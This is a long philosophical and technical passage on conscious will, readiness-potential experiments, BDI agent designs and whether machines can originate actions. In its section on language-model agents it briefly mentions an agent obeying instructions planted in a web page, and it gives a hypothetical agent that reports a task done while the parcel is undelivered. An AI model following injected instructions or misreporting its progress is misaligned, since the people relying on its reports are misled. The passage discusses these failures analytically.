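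Libet himself kept a role for consciousness. According to *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain*, he proposed that an action begins unconsciously but that the person can still consciously veto it before moving.

### Predicting a choice from a brain scan

Critics could blame a gap of a few hundred milliseconds on inaccurate reports. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues reported a much longer gap in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*. Their participants lay in a scanner that tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, and watched a letter that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a left or right button, then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. In about nine trials out of ten, the reported decision came within a second of the press.

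The team trained a program to distinguish the brain patterns that preceded left presses from those that preceded right presses. Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and in part of the parietal cortex, further back, predicted the choice 7 seconds before the participants made it consciously. Because the blood signal lags behind the activity of brain cells, the true lead may have been as long as 10 seconds. According to the graphs, the program's accuracy in these regions was roughly 60 per cent at best, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

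An error in remembering a letter can't explain a lead of 7 seconds. But an accuracy of 60 per cent is too low to show that the brain had already decided. The program may have picked up a slight leaning towards one button, which the participant could still go against. John-Dylan Haynes, one of the researchers, said in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that the team had yet to find out whether a prepared decision can be reversed.

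The choice was also unusual. The researchers selected people who pressed the two buttons about equally often without being asked to, and told them not to plan or follow a pattern. The participants had no reason to prefer either button, so there was nothing to outweigh a small leaning toward one. Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) quotes Haynes as saying that real-life decisions, such as which house to buy or which job to take, are hard to reproduce in a scanner.

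### A ramp made of noise

The readiness potential may not be the trace of a decision at all. In a model by Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, a person's tendency to move is a quantity *x* that changes a little at each moment. In simplified form, over a short time Δt:

change in *x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δt + random noise

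*I* is a constant push towards moving, which in these experiments comes from the instruction to move at some point. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains *x* faster as *x* rises. The person moves when *x* crosses a threshold. If the push is weak, *x* hovers around *I*/*k*, below the threshold, until a chance run of noise carries it over.

The smooth ramp in the recordings then comes from how researchers average them. They align the trials at the moment of movement, so every trial ends with *x* reaching the threshold from below. The average therefore rises gradually, even though no process of deciding began when the rise did. On this account, the decision to move occurs when *x* crosses the threshold, which is much closer to the time of the reported urge.

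The model also predicts that when an unexpected signal tells people to move at once, they will respond fastest if *x* already happens to be high. Schurger and colleagues confirmed this in a second experiment. A slow negative drift began well before the interruptions that people answered quickly, even though they were not preparing to move at that moment.

Later experiments suggest that noise may not be the whole explanation. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, had people wait for a target and either let them choose when to skip ahead or told them when to do so. Before self-chosen skips, brain activity varied less from trial to trial. The accumulator model could reproduce this if the researchers also assumed that the noise shrank before such actions, which suggests some consistent preparation. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023),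 in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, pointed out that a steady climb whose speed varies randomly between trials would also explain the ramp and the waiting times.

Researchers have since asked whether the early readiness potential is related to awareness. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) investigated this without a clock in *Probing for intentions*. Twenty-four students pressed a space bar whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials, a tone sounded before they had moved, and they had to keep still and say whether they had been preparing to press. Earlier studies of this kind had found a build-up like the readiness potential before the tone when people answered yes.

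When Gavenas and colleagues excluded the trials in which the students pressed anyway because the tone came too late for them to stop, the build-up was no longer related to the answers. The relationship reappeared when they mixed these failed stops back in with the "yes" trials. They concluded that the early readiness potential does not mark the start of a conscious intention, and their computer models fit better with the idea that people, when asked, consult a randomly fluctuating process. They treated 200 milliseconds before a movement as the point of no return, which leaves little time for Libet's veto if the urge appears at about the same moment.

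Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) varied how predictable the sensory results of a button press were for 36 people. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, they concluded that the readiness potential carries a prediction of those results. If so, the signal is more than averaged noise, but predicting what a press will produce is not the same as deciding to press.

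It is therefore doubtful that the brain has already made an unconscious decision when the readiness potential begins. This removes an argument against the first-personal view but does not support that view. As *From Freedom From to Freedom To* observes, the noise account leaves room for a conscious decision to move now, but if the threshold crossing is random, it is unclear what that decision contributes.

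### Choices that matter

Philosophers including Tim Bayne and Alfred Mele have argued that a spontaneous finger movement is a poor example of deliberate action. The students with the clock had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Norman and Shallice place even voluntarily lifting an arm near zero on the scale of how much will an action takes.

The students did have reasons for taking part. They had understood the instructions and consciously formed the intention to flex a wrist on each trial, and this intention may have helped cause every movement that followed. *The performance of mind* similarly argues that the decision to move came before the readiness potential, and that only awareness of the exact timing came late.

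Philosophy of Brains' *On Automaticity and Control* defines a process as controlled with respect to a feature if it has that feature because the agent intended it to, and as automatic in that respect otherwise. The student intended to flex the right wrist but did not intend the exact moment, so the movement was controlled as a wrist flex but automatic in its timing. Much deliberate action is similar. A woman who decides on Monday to take a job may sign the contract on Thursday without deciding exactly when the pen will touch the paper.

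This reply shows only that an earlier conscious intention could have been a cause. Nobody recorded the brain activity that led up to the students' intention to take part, and that intention presumably had unconscious causes too. Those causes wouldn't make the intention ineffective, but someone who believes in agent causation, the view that the agent herself must start the action, would want more than an effective intention.

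Choices with consequences may also involve different brain activity. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, asked people to choose between charities. In deliberate trials, the choice affected which charity could receive $1,000. In arbitrary trials, both charities could receive the same amount whatever the person chose. The usual readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but not before the deliberate ones. This seriously weakens generalisations from finger movements to decisions about jobs or houses. It still doesn't show that consciousness starts deliberate actions, because other unconscious activity could have come first.

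László Bernáth defends a more radical reply in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (2020), a collection edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims. He argues that experiments like Libet's can't refute theories on which only certain kinds of decision are free unless the experiments test those kinds of decision. The logic is sound, but it protects such theories from the evidence without giving a reason to believe them. Bernáth does suggest ways to modify the experiments so they could test these decisions.

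### What a builder can use

The evidence for supervisory control is more useful to a builder than evidence about the timing of wrist movements. Cooper and Shallice (2000), in *Contention scheduling and the control of routine activities*, implemented the competition between schemas as a computer program. The program carried out organised sequences of routine actions. When they damaged it, it made errors similar in kind to those of patients who can no longer organise everyday tasks.

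A delivery robot could use the same division of labour. Fast routines would handle driving and docking, and a slower supervisor would step in when a corridor was shut, a routine failed or a mistake would be serious. Without the supervisor, the robot might have problems like those of the frontal patients, and keep returning to the blocked corridor or change course at every new thing it detected. The builder would still have to work out how the supervisor plans, because Norman and Shallice explained how it influences schemas in much more detail than how it plans.

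This doesn't settle whether the supervisor needs experience. In people, supervised action usually comes with awareness, so it is hard to tell whether the experience helps produce the action or only accompanies the processing that produces it. Even if the students had reported their urge a full second before moving, the brain processes underlying the urge could have come just as early and might have been enough by themselves. If the urge comes too late to start a wrist movement, a defender of the first-personal view can still say that an agent must experience its deliberation, whether or not the experience triggers anything.

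Experience might also matter if free and responsible agents must care about their choices, and caring requires the capacity to feel emotion. Feltz and colleagues describe a study by Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall based on this hypothesis. Participants' judgements about when robots have free will tentatively supported it, but these judgements are evidence about how people attribute free will and don't establish whether a robot needs feelings to have it.

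## Programs that deliberate and commit to plans

Norman and Shallice did not explain how their supervisory system works out a new plan when a routine fails. AI researchers needed an answer before they could build programs that keep working as their surroundings change. Many borrowed Bratman's idea that an intention settles what to do and so saves further thinking, and used it to design the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture, which stores the three separately.

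### Why a program would need intentions

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, derived the three stores from the demands of air traffic management. Their example system estimates when each aircraft will arrive, puts the arrivals in order and sends instructions to the pilots. It gets wind readings from only some aircraft at some places, and no single reading shows the whole wind field, so it has to keep and update a record, which Rao and Georgeff call its beliefs. The system also has to store its objectives, which they call its desires. These might include landing one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01, and they may not all be achievable together.

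A program with only these two stores could work out the best action from scratch each time, but the wind may shift while it is still calculating, or while the aircraft are flying to meet the times it has assigned. Under decision theory, the program would recalculate after every change. Conventional programs, once started, run to the end. Rao and Georgeff rejected both policies, because constant recalculation uses up time that the program could spend acting, and running to the end may mean carrying out a plan that can no longer succeed. The program therefore needs a third store, for its intentions, which holds the course of action it has chosen so that it can keep to it for a while and review it now and then.

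Rao and Georgeff's argument depends on the program being slow compared with its surroundings. A program that could recalculate everything instantly would not need to store a choice. Bratman argues for stable plans in people on similar grounds.

### The loop

A BDI program runs in a loop. In this simplified version, each name followed by brackets stands for a procedure that the programmer has to write.

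```
reconsider := true
repeat
    percept := observe()
    beliefs := revise(beliefs, percept)
    if reconsider then
        options    := generate_options(beliefs, desires)
        options    := filter(options, intentions)
        intentions := deliberate(options, intentions)
        plan       := choose_plan(intentions, beliefs)
    execute(next step of plan)
    remove achieved or impossible intentions
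    reconsider := worth_rethinking(beliefs, intentions, plan)
until switched off
```

Suppose the delivery robot runs this loop, and at 11:30 someone loads it with a parcel that has to reach the third floor before noon. Its beliefs include its position, its battery level and a map on which every corridor is open. Its desires are to deliver parcels and to keep its battery charged, so the option generator returns two options, delivering the parcel and recharging. The robot has no intentions yet, so the filter removes nothing. The deliberation procedure selects delivery because the battery is half full, and the robot gets a route along the east corridor and up in the lift. It drives the first few metres. Nothing relevant has changed, so on the next cycles it skips the four indented lines and keeps driving.

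At 11:40 the robot reaches the corridor that the cleaners have closed. The next step of the plan fails, which sets `reconsider` to true, and on the following cycle the robot marks the corridor as shut. Meanwhile, a request arrives to collect a package from the far end of the building at 11:50. The filter discards this option because the robot couldn't do it and still deliver the parcel by noon. The robot's new plan is to wait two minutes in case the cleaners finish. When the timer runs out, it goes through the indented lines again and plans a route through the west corridor. The robot has now changed its plan twice while keeping the intention it has had since 11:30.

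A filter this strict would also discard the option of leaving the building when a fire alarm rings. Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack therefore let sufficiently urgent options override the filter in the design they published in 1988.

On every cycle, Rao and Georgeff's interpreter reads a queue of events, generates options from them, deliberates, acts, and drops intentions that it has achieved or can't achieve. It has no separate test for reconsidering, so programmers control how much an agent rethinks by controlling which changes reach the queue, and when.

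### From a logic to a working system

Rao and Georgeff also wanted to prove in advance how an agent would behave, which required a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions. They began with a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever the agent has a choice and wherever the outcome depends on chance. The robot, for example, can choose the east or west corridor, and the east corridor may turn out to be open or shut. Splitting the tree at the chance branch gives one tree in which the east corridor is open and another in which it is shut. Each tree is a possible world, and its remaining branches are the robot's choices. The worlds the robot treats as possible represent its beliefs. The paths through them on which it delivers the parcel by noon represent its desires, and the best of those paths represent its intentions.

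*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff 1991) sets out an earlier version of this logic, in which people need not intend everything they believe will follow from what they intend. Otherwise, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt would intend to be in pain. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, a person has something as a goal only if it is true in all her goal worlds, and these may include worlds she doesn't believe possible, such as one with painless dentistry. The patient isn't in pain in that world, so pain isn't one of her goals. This fits the case of the man who is paid to pump poisoned water and poisons the household without intending to.

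The programs don't reason in this logic. A theorem prover might take an unlimited time to reach an answer, and the robot would stand at the barrier until it finished. Rao (1996) gives the complexity of theorem proving as the main reason working BDI systems have represented the three attitudes as data structures instead of logical operators. One of the first such systems, the Procedural Reasoning System, stored only simple facts about the present. With a system like that, the robot could store that the east corridor is shut, but not that either the east or the west corridor is shut.

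The same system used a library of plans that people had written. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the program can use the plan, and a body of actions and subgoals. An intention is a stack of these plans. For the robot, the plan for delivering the parcel is at the bottom, the plan for reaching the third floor is above it, and the plan for using the lift is on top. When the robot leaves the lift, the program removes the top plan and continues with the one below. An engineer can read the stack downwards as a series of answers to Anscombe's question "Why?": the robot is taking the lift to reach the third floor, and it is going there to deliver the parcel.

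Rao and Georgeff described an air traffic system of this kind, called OASIS, which was being tested at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had one agent for each arriving aircraft and others for tasks such as modelling the wind, with up to seventy or eighty running at once. The agent that put the aircraft in order kept to its sequence until it believed either that all of them had landed or that the next one could no longer meet its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, it did not recalculate the sequence.

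In a separate air-combat simulation, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with BDI plans cut the time to change the pilots' tactics from two months to less than a day. These reports come from the people who built the technology and mainly show that it made complicated software easier to write and change. They aren't controlled tests of whether agents with intentions perform better than agents without them.

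### When an agent may drop a goal

The loop removes intentions that are achieved or impossible, but a designer could choose other rules. In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out to make explicit when an agent can drop its goals. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that φ, where φ is some condition such as "the parcel is in the room", if:

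1. *x* has chosen that φ will be true later;
2. *x* believes that φ is false now;
3. before *x* gives up that choice, *x* will come to believe either that φ is true or that φ will never be true.

Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, give the definition in symbols. With single letters for the attitudes, it has one line for each condition:

```
Pφ  =  C(Lφ)
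       and  B(¬φ)
       and  [ Bφ or B(□¬φ) ]  precedes  ¬C(Lφ)
```

Pφ means that *x* has the persistent goal that φ, C means "*x* has chosen that", and B means "*x* believes that". Lφ means that φ is false now but will be true at some point, ¬ means "not", and □ means "always". One condition precedes another if, should the second ever come true, the first comes true before it. Cohen and Levesque called C "goal", but the change of name doesn't affect the logic.

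Cohen and Levesque then defined an agent as intending an action when it has a persistent goal of doing the action immediately after believing that it is about to do it. The belief condition excludes some accidents. If a memory fault sent the delivery robot rolling into the lift, the robot would not have entered intentionally, because it did not believe beforehand that it was about to enter.

Creel and colleagues describe several faults that Munindar Singh found in this theory and try to repair them. One is that the theory implies nobody can intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. An agent with a persistent goal must believe that what it aims for is not yet true, but someone who has just swung an axe can't believe that she hasn't just swung it. Creel and colleagues reply that people intend actions for the sake of outcomes. A lumberjack wants each stroke to deepen the cut, so each stroke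 serves a different outcome.

Another fault in the original definition is that an agent with two intentions must know in advance exactly how it will fit the steps together, which a robot with two parcels rarely does. Creel and colleagues therefore separate a weak intention, a commitment that may still lack a full plan, from a strong intention, for which the agent has a plan that it is about to carry out. This brings the logic closer to Bratman's partial plans. They also had to assume that agents don't put things off for ever, because in the original theory a goal could come true just because the agent kept it, without acting on it.

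Rao and Georgeff refused to define intentions in terms of beliefs and goals, as Cohen and Levesque had done. Treating intentions as a separate attitude allowed them to describe agents with different rules for giving up. By 1995 they distinguished three:

- A blindly committed agent rejects any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. If the recipient's room is locked until Monday, a blindly committed robot refuses to register this and keeps trying the door.
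- A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops commitments accordingly. It gives up at the locked door, but if the sender no longer wants the parcel delivered, it delivers it anyway.
- An open-minded agent also drops commitments when its desires change, so the robot turns back if it no longer has any desire to make the delivery.

Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal comes closest to single-minded commitment. They also allowed a weaker kind, which the agent may also drop if some other condition holds, such as the sender cancelling the order. Rao and Georgeff left the choice of rule to the designer. A designer might want something close to blind commitment, foolish as it sounds, if other machines have to rely on the robot arriving when it said it would.

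Yoav Shoham went further and proposed in the early 1990s that programmers write programs in terms of mental states. In his agent-oriented programming, a program consists of agents whose states include beliefs, capabilities and commitments. The agents exchange information and requests. Botti describes this as a social view of computing. In AGENT-0, the language Shoham designed to illustrate the idea, the programmer writes rules for taking on commitments. For example, a rule might commit the delivery robot to a delivery if the front desk asks for one and the robot believes its battery will last. For Shoham, a commitment is usually made to another agent, and a decision is a commitment to oneself. Many later agent languages have no explicit beliefs or intentions.

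### Bold and cautious agents

None of these logics specifies how often an agent should reconsider its plans, so researchers used simulations to find out. Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, simulated a robot in a world that changes unpredictably, with adjustable settings for both. The world is a grid in which holes appear and disappear, and the robot scores points by pushing tiles into them. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version in which the agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. A cautious agent reconsidered at every opportunity, while a bold one finished its current plan first.

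When the world changed slowly, bold agents scored better, because cautious ones spent time rethinking plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents did better, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. In later Tileworld experiments, which replicated and extended these results, the usefulness of filtering out new options again depended strongly on the environment. The reason cautious agents overtake bold ones as change speeds up also applies in an office, but the point at which they do so in Tileworld doesn't carry over, because an office is very different from a grid with holes.

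Suppose the delivery robot has a ten-step plan and each reconsideration takes 0.5 minutes. If the robot misses one or more corridor closures, it loses 6 minutes in total on the trip. Reconsidering at every step takes 10 × 0.5 = 5 minutes and catches every closure. If the robot never reconsiders, it saves those 5 minutes but risks the 6-minute loss. When the chance of a closure at each step is *p*, the chance of at least one in ten steps is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, so the average loss is 6 × (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰) minutes.

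| Policy | Average cost if *p* is 2% | Average cost if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsider at every step | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Never reconsider | about 1.1 minutes | about 5.4 minutes |
| Reconsider only when a sensor reports a relevant change | 0.1 minutes | 1 minute |

The two extreme policies take the same time on average when *p* is about 16 per cent. Below that, the bold policy is the better of the two. The last policy is faster than either, because the robot deliberates for only half a minute per change, and the average trip has only 0.2 changes in the calm building and two in the busy one. This policy assumes, as Rao and Georgeff did, that the program can detect significant changes instantly. That is plausible when a corridor is closed, but not when a recipient has gone home early.

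Ideally, an agent would reconsider its intentions exactly when doing so would change them. It usually can't know this without reconsidering, so a real program relies on signs that are easy to check, such as a failed step. Stable plans also become less useful as the world changes faster or deliberation takes less computation, which limits Bratman's case for them.

### How a language-model agent works

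BDI programmers wrote the plans themselves. In a language-model agent, the model generates them. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the ordinary code that runs the model in a loop the harness. Suppose the office puts a language-model agent in charge of the delivery robot. A trip then goes as follows:

1. The harness assembles a prompt, a text that contains standing instructions, the task, descriptions of the available tools and a record of events so far.
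2. The model generates a continuation of this text. This may include some reasoning and a plan, and it ends with a request to use a tool, for example to drive to the lift by the east corridor.
3. The harness extracts the request, checks that the robot's permissions cover it, and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the result to the record and returns to the first step. It stops when the model generates a final report instead of a tool request, or when the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

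At the barrier, the tool returns a message that something is blocking the path. The harness adds this to the prompt, and the model might then generate a sentence such as "The east corridor is closed, so I'll wait two minutes and then try the west one", followed by a request to wait. Nobody had to write a rule for closed corridors, and the model could probably also produce a sensible plan for a flooded corridor or a crowded lift, which a BDI robot's plan library might not cover.

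Botti thinks "agentic AI" is often just a fashionable name for the intelligent agents that researchers have studied for decades, and he wants developers to use that research. Both kinds of program run the same loop of observing, selecting an action and carrying it out, which supports his view. They differ more in where they keep their goals and plans.

| | BDI program | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
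| Information about the world | A store of facts that the program updates | Text in the prompt, and what the model learned in training |
| Goals | A list of desires | Instructions in the prompt, and tendencies from training |
| Plan | A stack of plans | Text in the prompt, or in a file that the harness keeps |
| Why later steps follow the plan | The interpreter runs the next step on the stack | The model generates its next output from a text that includes the plan |
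| When the plan can change | When a procedure or an event triggers reconsideration | At every call to the model |

The information in the first row takes the place of a BDI program's beliefs. Whether a language model really has beliefs is a separate question.

### What holds a plan in place

A BDI program keeps to its plan because the interpreter will not run anything else until something triggers reconsideration. In a basic language-model agent, nothing enforces the plan. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so the plan affects later steps only if it is in the prompt, alongside much other text. Even then, the model may generate a step that ignores the plan, and the harness will run that step if the permissions allow. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, similarly observes that a language model can reason fluently without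 maintaining durable commitments.

In Kinny and Georgeff's terms, such an agent can reconsider its plan as often as a very cautious one, because every call to the model could produce a new plan. But it doesn't necessarily use these opportunities well, and it might continue with an old plan after the facts have changed, just because the plan is still in the prompt and the next step is the obvious continuation.

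An agent can drift from its goal in several ways. When the record gets too long, the harness may replace part of it with a summary that leaves out a condition such as "before noon". The model may follow instructions contained in a web page or message that the agent reads. A subtask can also crowd out the task it was meant to serve. Suppose the lift is out of order and the robot's agent contacts the maintenance system. Forty messages later, most of the prompt is about the lift, and the agent reports that an engineer is on the way as if it had finished, though the parcel is still on board. A BDI program would still have the delivery on its stack, beneath the lift subtask.

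In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. Every model drifted from its goal to some degree. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet with additional scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. Models tended to drift as the prompt got longer and they became more likely to copy patterns in it.

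*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending-machine business over a long period. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went wrong. The models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders, or got stuck on something irrelevant, and they rarely recovered. These failures had no clear connection with when the prompt reached its maximum length, so a shortage of memory probably doesn't explain them. An agent may fail to act on its plan even when the plan is still available to it.

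Newer models have overtaken the ones in both experiments, so the results are weak evidence of how often today's agents drift. They are better evidence that writing down a goal doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep to it. A builder can respond by moving some of the BDI structure into the harness. The harness could store the goal and the plan outside the prompt's running record, insert them again at every call, and reject tool requests that conflict with them. It could also allow a change of plan only after a failed step or a new instruction. Recognising a conflict is difficult, though. A BDI filter compares entries in a fixed format, but a harness would have to compare a plan in ordinary English with the model's latest output, and it may need another language model to do that.

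Agents also differ in how they start. Ferreira observes that most current agents are reactive, meaning they start only when a request, a schedule or some other outside event triggers them. He calls the question of whether and when to act the activation problem. A BDI robot with a low battery can generate the option of recharging without a request, because its loop runs continuously and its desires include a charged battery. A language-model agent can do the same only if the harness calls the model regularly and the prompt includes something to watch for. Ferreira adds that storing an intention doesn't determine when to act on it, which is a problem for BDI designs too.

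### Whether anyone is deliberating

BDI programs supply much of what someone building an actor would need. They represent goals and ways to reach them, settle on an option, keep to partial plans and give them up under stated conditions. Some also weigh conflicting considerations. The OASIS sequencing agent, for example, used a cost function to compare landing orders. Language-model agents do many of these things less reliably but in a far wider range of situations.

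How much a program deliberates depends on what the programmer puts into its deliberation procedure. The procedure could compare every option against every desire or simply return the first option on the list, and the loop would run either way. The labels on the program's data structures are no better evidence of deliberation than the procedure's name, and Rao and Georgeff didn't rely on them. They wrote that a system specified in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions need not have separate data structures for them. They recommended such structures because they help the system communicate with people and make it easier to build, check and maintain.

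If deliberating means settling an open question by comparing options, then a well-built BDI program deliberates, within narrow limits. While the robot waits at the barrier, its program has several possible routes and hasn't yet selected one. The woman with two job offers is in a similar position, but she is also aware of having to choose. We can't tell from the pseudocode whether the robot is aware of anything during those two minutes, because no line of the loop refers to such awareness and the program would run the same way with or without it.

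A sentence like "I'm torn between waiting and going round" is weak evidence of experience when a language-model agent generates it. The model learned to generate text from a large amount of human writing, in which people who are torn between two options often say so, and it could have learned to produce such sentences without ever being torn.

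## Whether a machine could originate its own actions

Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, argued that every agent needs a way of thinking about itself that computers lack. People express this way of thinking when they use the word "I". By her argument, when a language-model agent generates "I'm torn between waiting and going round", the "I" only refers to the agent that produced the sentence.

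### Three premises about "I"

Baker's argument runs as follows:

1. To be an agent, an entity must be able to form intentions.
2. To form intentions, an entity must have an irreducible first-person perspective.
3. Machines lack an irreducible first-person perspective.

Therefore, machines are not agents. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. If Baker is right, computers also can't lie, make promises, ask questions or be malevolent, because all of these require intentions.

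She treated the first premise as a definition. An agent must be capable of having the thought that it intends to do something, but it needn't put that thought into words. Someone can intend to reach a lecture on time without ever saying so.

The second premise rests on a model of intending that Baker took from the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda. On this model, to intend to go home is to think "I shall go home" and endorse the thought. Unlike a prediction about oneself, this thought connects the thinker with the action in a practical way that helps bring the action about. The thinker must also think of himself as "I". If Jones linked going home only with a man who happens to be Jones, he would not be intending to go home.

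Baker showed the difference with a story about J. Johnson, a New York millionaire. After being kidnapped and hit on the head, he wakes in Vermont with no memory of his earlier life and finds work on a sheep farm. He reads about J. Johnson, the missing millionaire, and believes that J. Johnson is wealthy, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that J. Johnson's empire has collapsed. Now he believes that he is wealthy and that J. Johnson is not. Because he can believe that he is wealthy without believing that J. Johnson is, and the reverse, these are different beliefs about the same man. Baker called the first-person perspective irreducible because no name or description can replace "I" without changing the thought.

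The same difference affects what people do. If the newspaper reported that J. Johnson had to appear in court on Friday, the farmer might agree that J. Johnson ought to go but still stay with his sheep.

To support the third premise, Baker compared a computer that prints "I am in state S" with a bottle of poison labelled "Don't drink me". In both cases the pronoun refers to the right thing, but nobody thinks the bottle has a perspective. She thought that a computer's "I" works as a name, so it can refer to the wrong thing, which a person's "I" cannot. She imagined a computer, Q, that answers questions about itself and about another computer, R. Q gets third-person questions right, but whenever a question calls for "I", it answers as if it were R. By contrast, a woman who complains "I have heartburn" may be having a heart attack, but she can't be mistaken about whose chest hurts.

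Baker argued that a programmer couldn't supply the missing first-person perspective, because programs transform information by rules, and no rule leads from facts about somebody to the thought that one is that person. Oedipus, for example, knew that someone had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker added that people need some first-person beliefs before they can infer others, so a program that started with none could never acquire any.

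This last step is the weakest part of her argument. Children don't infer their first-person perspective from third-person facts either. They develop it, presumably through brain processes that have no perspective of their own. So a mechanism may still produce a first-person perspective, even if that perspective can't be inferred from third-person facts.

A machine can have a problem like J. Johnson's. Suppose an office has five delivery robots, and the building's control system sends them all the message "Robot 3 is blocking the lift". Robot 3 could store this message and repeat it on request without moving if its program doesn't connect the label "Robot 3" with the wheels it controls. Baker would say that making this connection only gives the program another name for itself. If that is right, a first-person perspective must involve more than the practical difference between knowing that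 somebody is in the way and knowing that one is in the way oneself.

Baker did not think she had to say what would convince her that a machine had a first-person perspective. She argued that nobody can list observable conditions sufficient for one, just as nobody can for other minds in general. She allowed that people might conceivably be justified in attributing one to a machine someday. Without such conditions, the third premise is difficult to test.

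### Berkich's reply, and "cold" meaning

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, mainly attacks the second premise. Davidson's account of acting with an intention requires only that a pro attitude and a belief cause the action in the right way, and it does not mention "I". Baker could answer that the belief has to be about the agent's own action, which would again require self-consciousness. Berkich replies that an agent can have a belief about itself without thinking of itself as "I". A caveman who sees a sabre-toothed tiger climbs a tree because he believes that doing so will save him. If he first had to endorse the thought "I shall climb this tree", the delay might kill him.

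As Berkich points out, Baker later moved some way towards this position. She distinguished a rudimentary first-person perspective, which infants and dogs have, from a robust one that only persons have. A dog that wants her bone can dig where she buried it without having a concept of herself, because she is automatically at the centre of her own world. A delivery robot with a BDI architecture is similar. Every plan on its stack is a plan for that robot, so the stack needs no entry for "I".

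Berkich's reply works best for actions that agents perform immediately. It has more difficulty with intentions for the future, which Davidson came to treat separately. A woman who intends on Monday to sign a contract on Thursday seems to need the thought that she will be the one signing it. Berkich also acknowledges that Davidson denied that animals have beliefs, and he concedes that further argument is needed to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires.

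He also criticises the third premise, because he thinks Baker's picture of programming is too narrow. It fits a wind-up toy car whose route depends on which notched disk a child inserts. Other machines gather information through sensors, learn by trial and error, or run programs that write further programs. Mission control gave the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity their destinations, for example, but the rovers built their own maps and compared routes by slope and obstacles. These examples show that a machine can get information that its programmer didn't supply, but not that any amount of information produces an irreducible first-person perspective. Berkich grants that nobody currently knows how to program one. His case therefore depends mostly on the second premise.

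Botelho, Nunes and colleagues (2015), in *Software Agents with Concerns of Their Own*, define the first-person meaning of an event as its importance to a system, given the system's goals, capabilities and environment, provided that the system itself recognises this importance. Such meaning is "phenomenal" if the system feels it and "cold" if the system only has the information. For example, a parent whose children are in the room knows that they are there and also has a certain feeling, while cold awareness would be the knowledge without the feeling.

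Their example is a robot that welds panels to car doors and fits the doors to cars. At first it just follows instructions and has no record of any goals. Botelho and colleagues wrote algorithms that would let such a robot observe its own behaviour and work out three kinds of information:

- what its behaviour could be interpreted as aiming at, which here is welded panels and fitted doors;
- the conditions and effects of each of its actions;
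- constraints on their order, such as having to weld a panel before fitting the door, because it can't weld a door that is already on the car.

The robot could then explain that it picked up the torch because this contributed to the weld. It would count a broken welding station as bad, but damage to a car's engine would not matter to it.

Botelho and colleagues say that, for their purpose, the goals need not really guide the robot, which only has to see itself as pursuing them. The robot in effect takes the third-personal view of itself, and Baker could object that the sheep farmer might also compile an excellent file on the aims of J. Johnson. But Botelho and colleagues also have the agent adopt the goals it has found and plan its later behaviour around them. A machine that did this would have something close to Baker's rudimentary perspective, though it would still lack the robust one.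 Botelho and colleagues leave phenomenal meaning to future research.

### Goals that came from someone else

The welding robot discovers its goals by observing behaviour that a programmer specified, so the goals are arguably the programmer's. Berkich describes this as a distinction between original and derived agency. If a designer decides what a machine is for, whatever the machine does extends the designer's agency, even when it surprises the designer. Cossette-Lefebvre raised a similar objection to AI agents at the IVADO symposium.

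The reply is again that human goals come from biology and upbringing. The courier may value punctuality because her parents did. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, by van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, builds outside influence into its model of an agent, whose goals always depend on its history, repertoire and environment.

A woman whose parents raised her to be a doctor may still practise medicine of her own accord. So the fact that designers choose a machine's goals on purpose, while evolution has no purposes, doesn't show that the machine can't originate its own actions. A more plausible difference is that the woman can question her goal and give it up, which the delivery robot can't do. A machine that learns may come to pursue something new, but if its trainers' rewards alone determine the change, it has not revised its goals for reasons of its own.

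Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, give the objection a form that doesn't depend on where goals first came from. They ask what sustains a system and its standards now, and they set three conditions for autonomous agency:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and by doing so separates itself from its environment.
- **Normativity:** what the system needs in order to keep going makes some things good for it and others bad.
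- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with the environment, which it regulates according to those norms.

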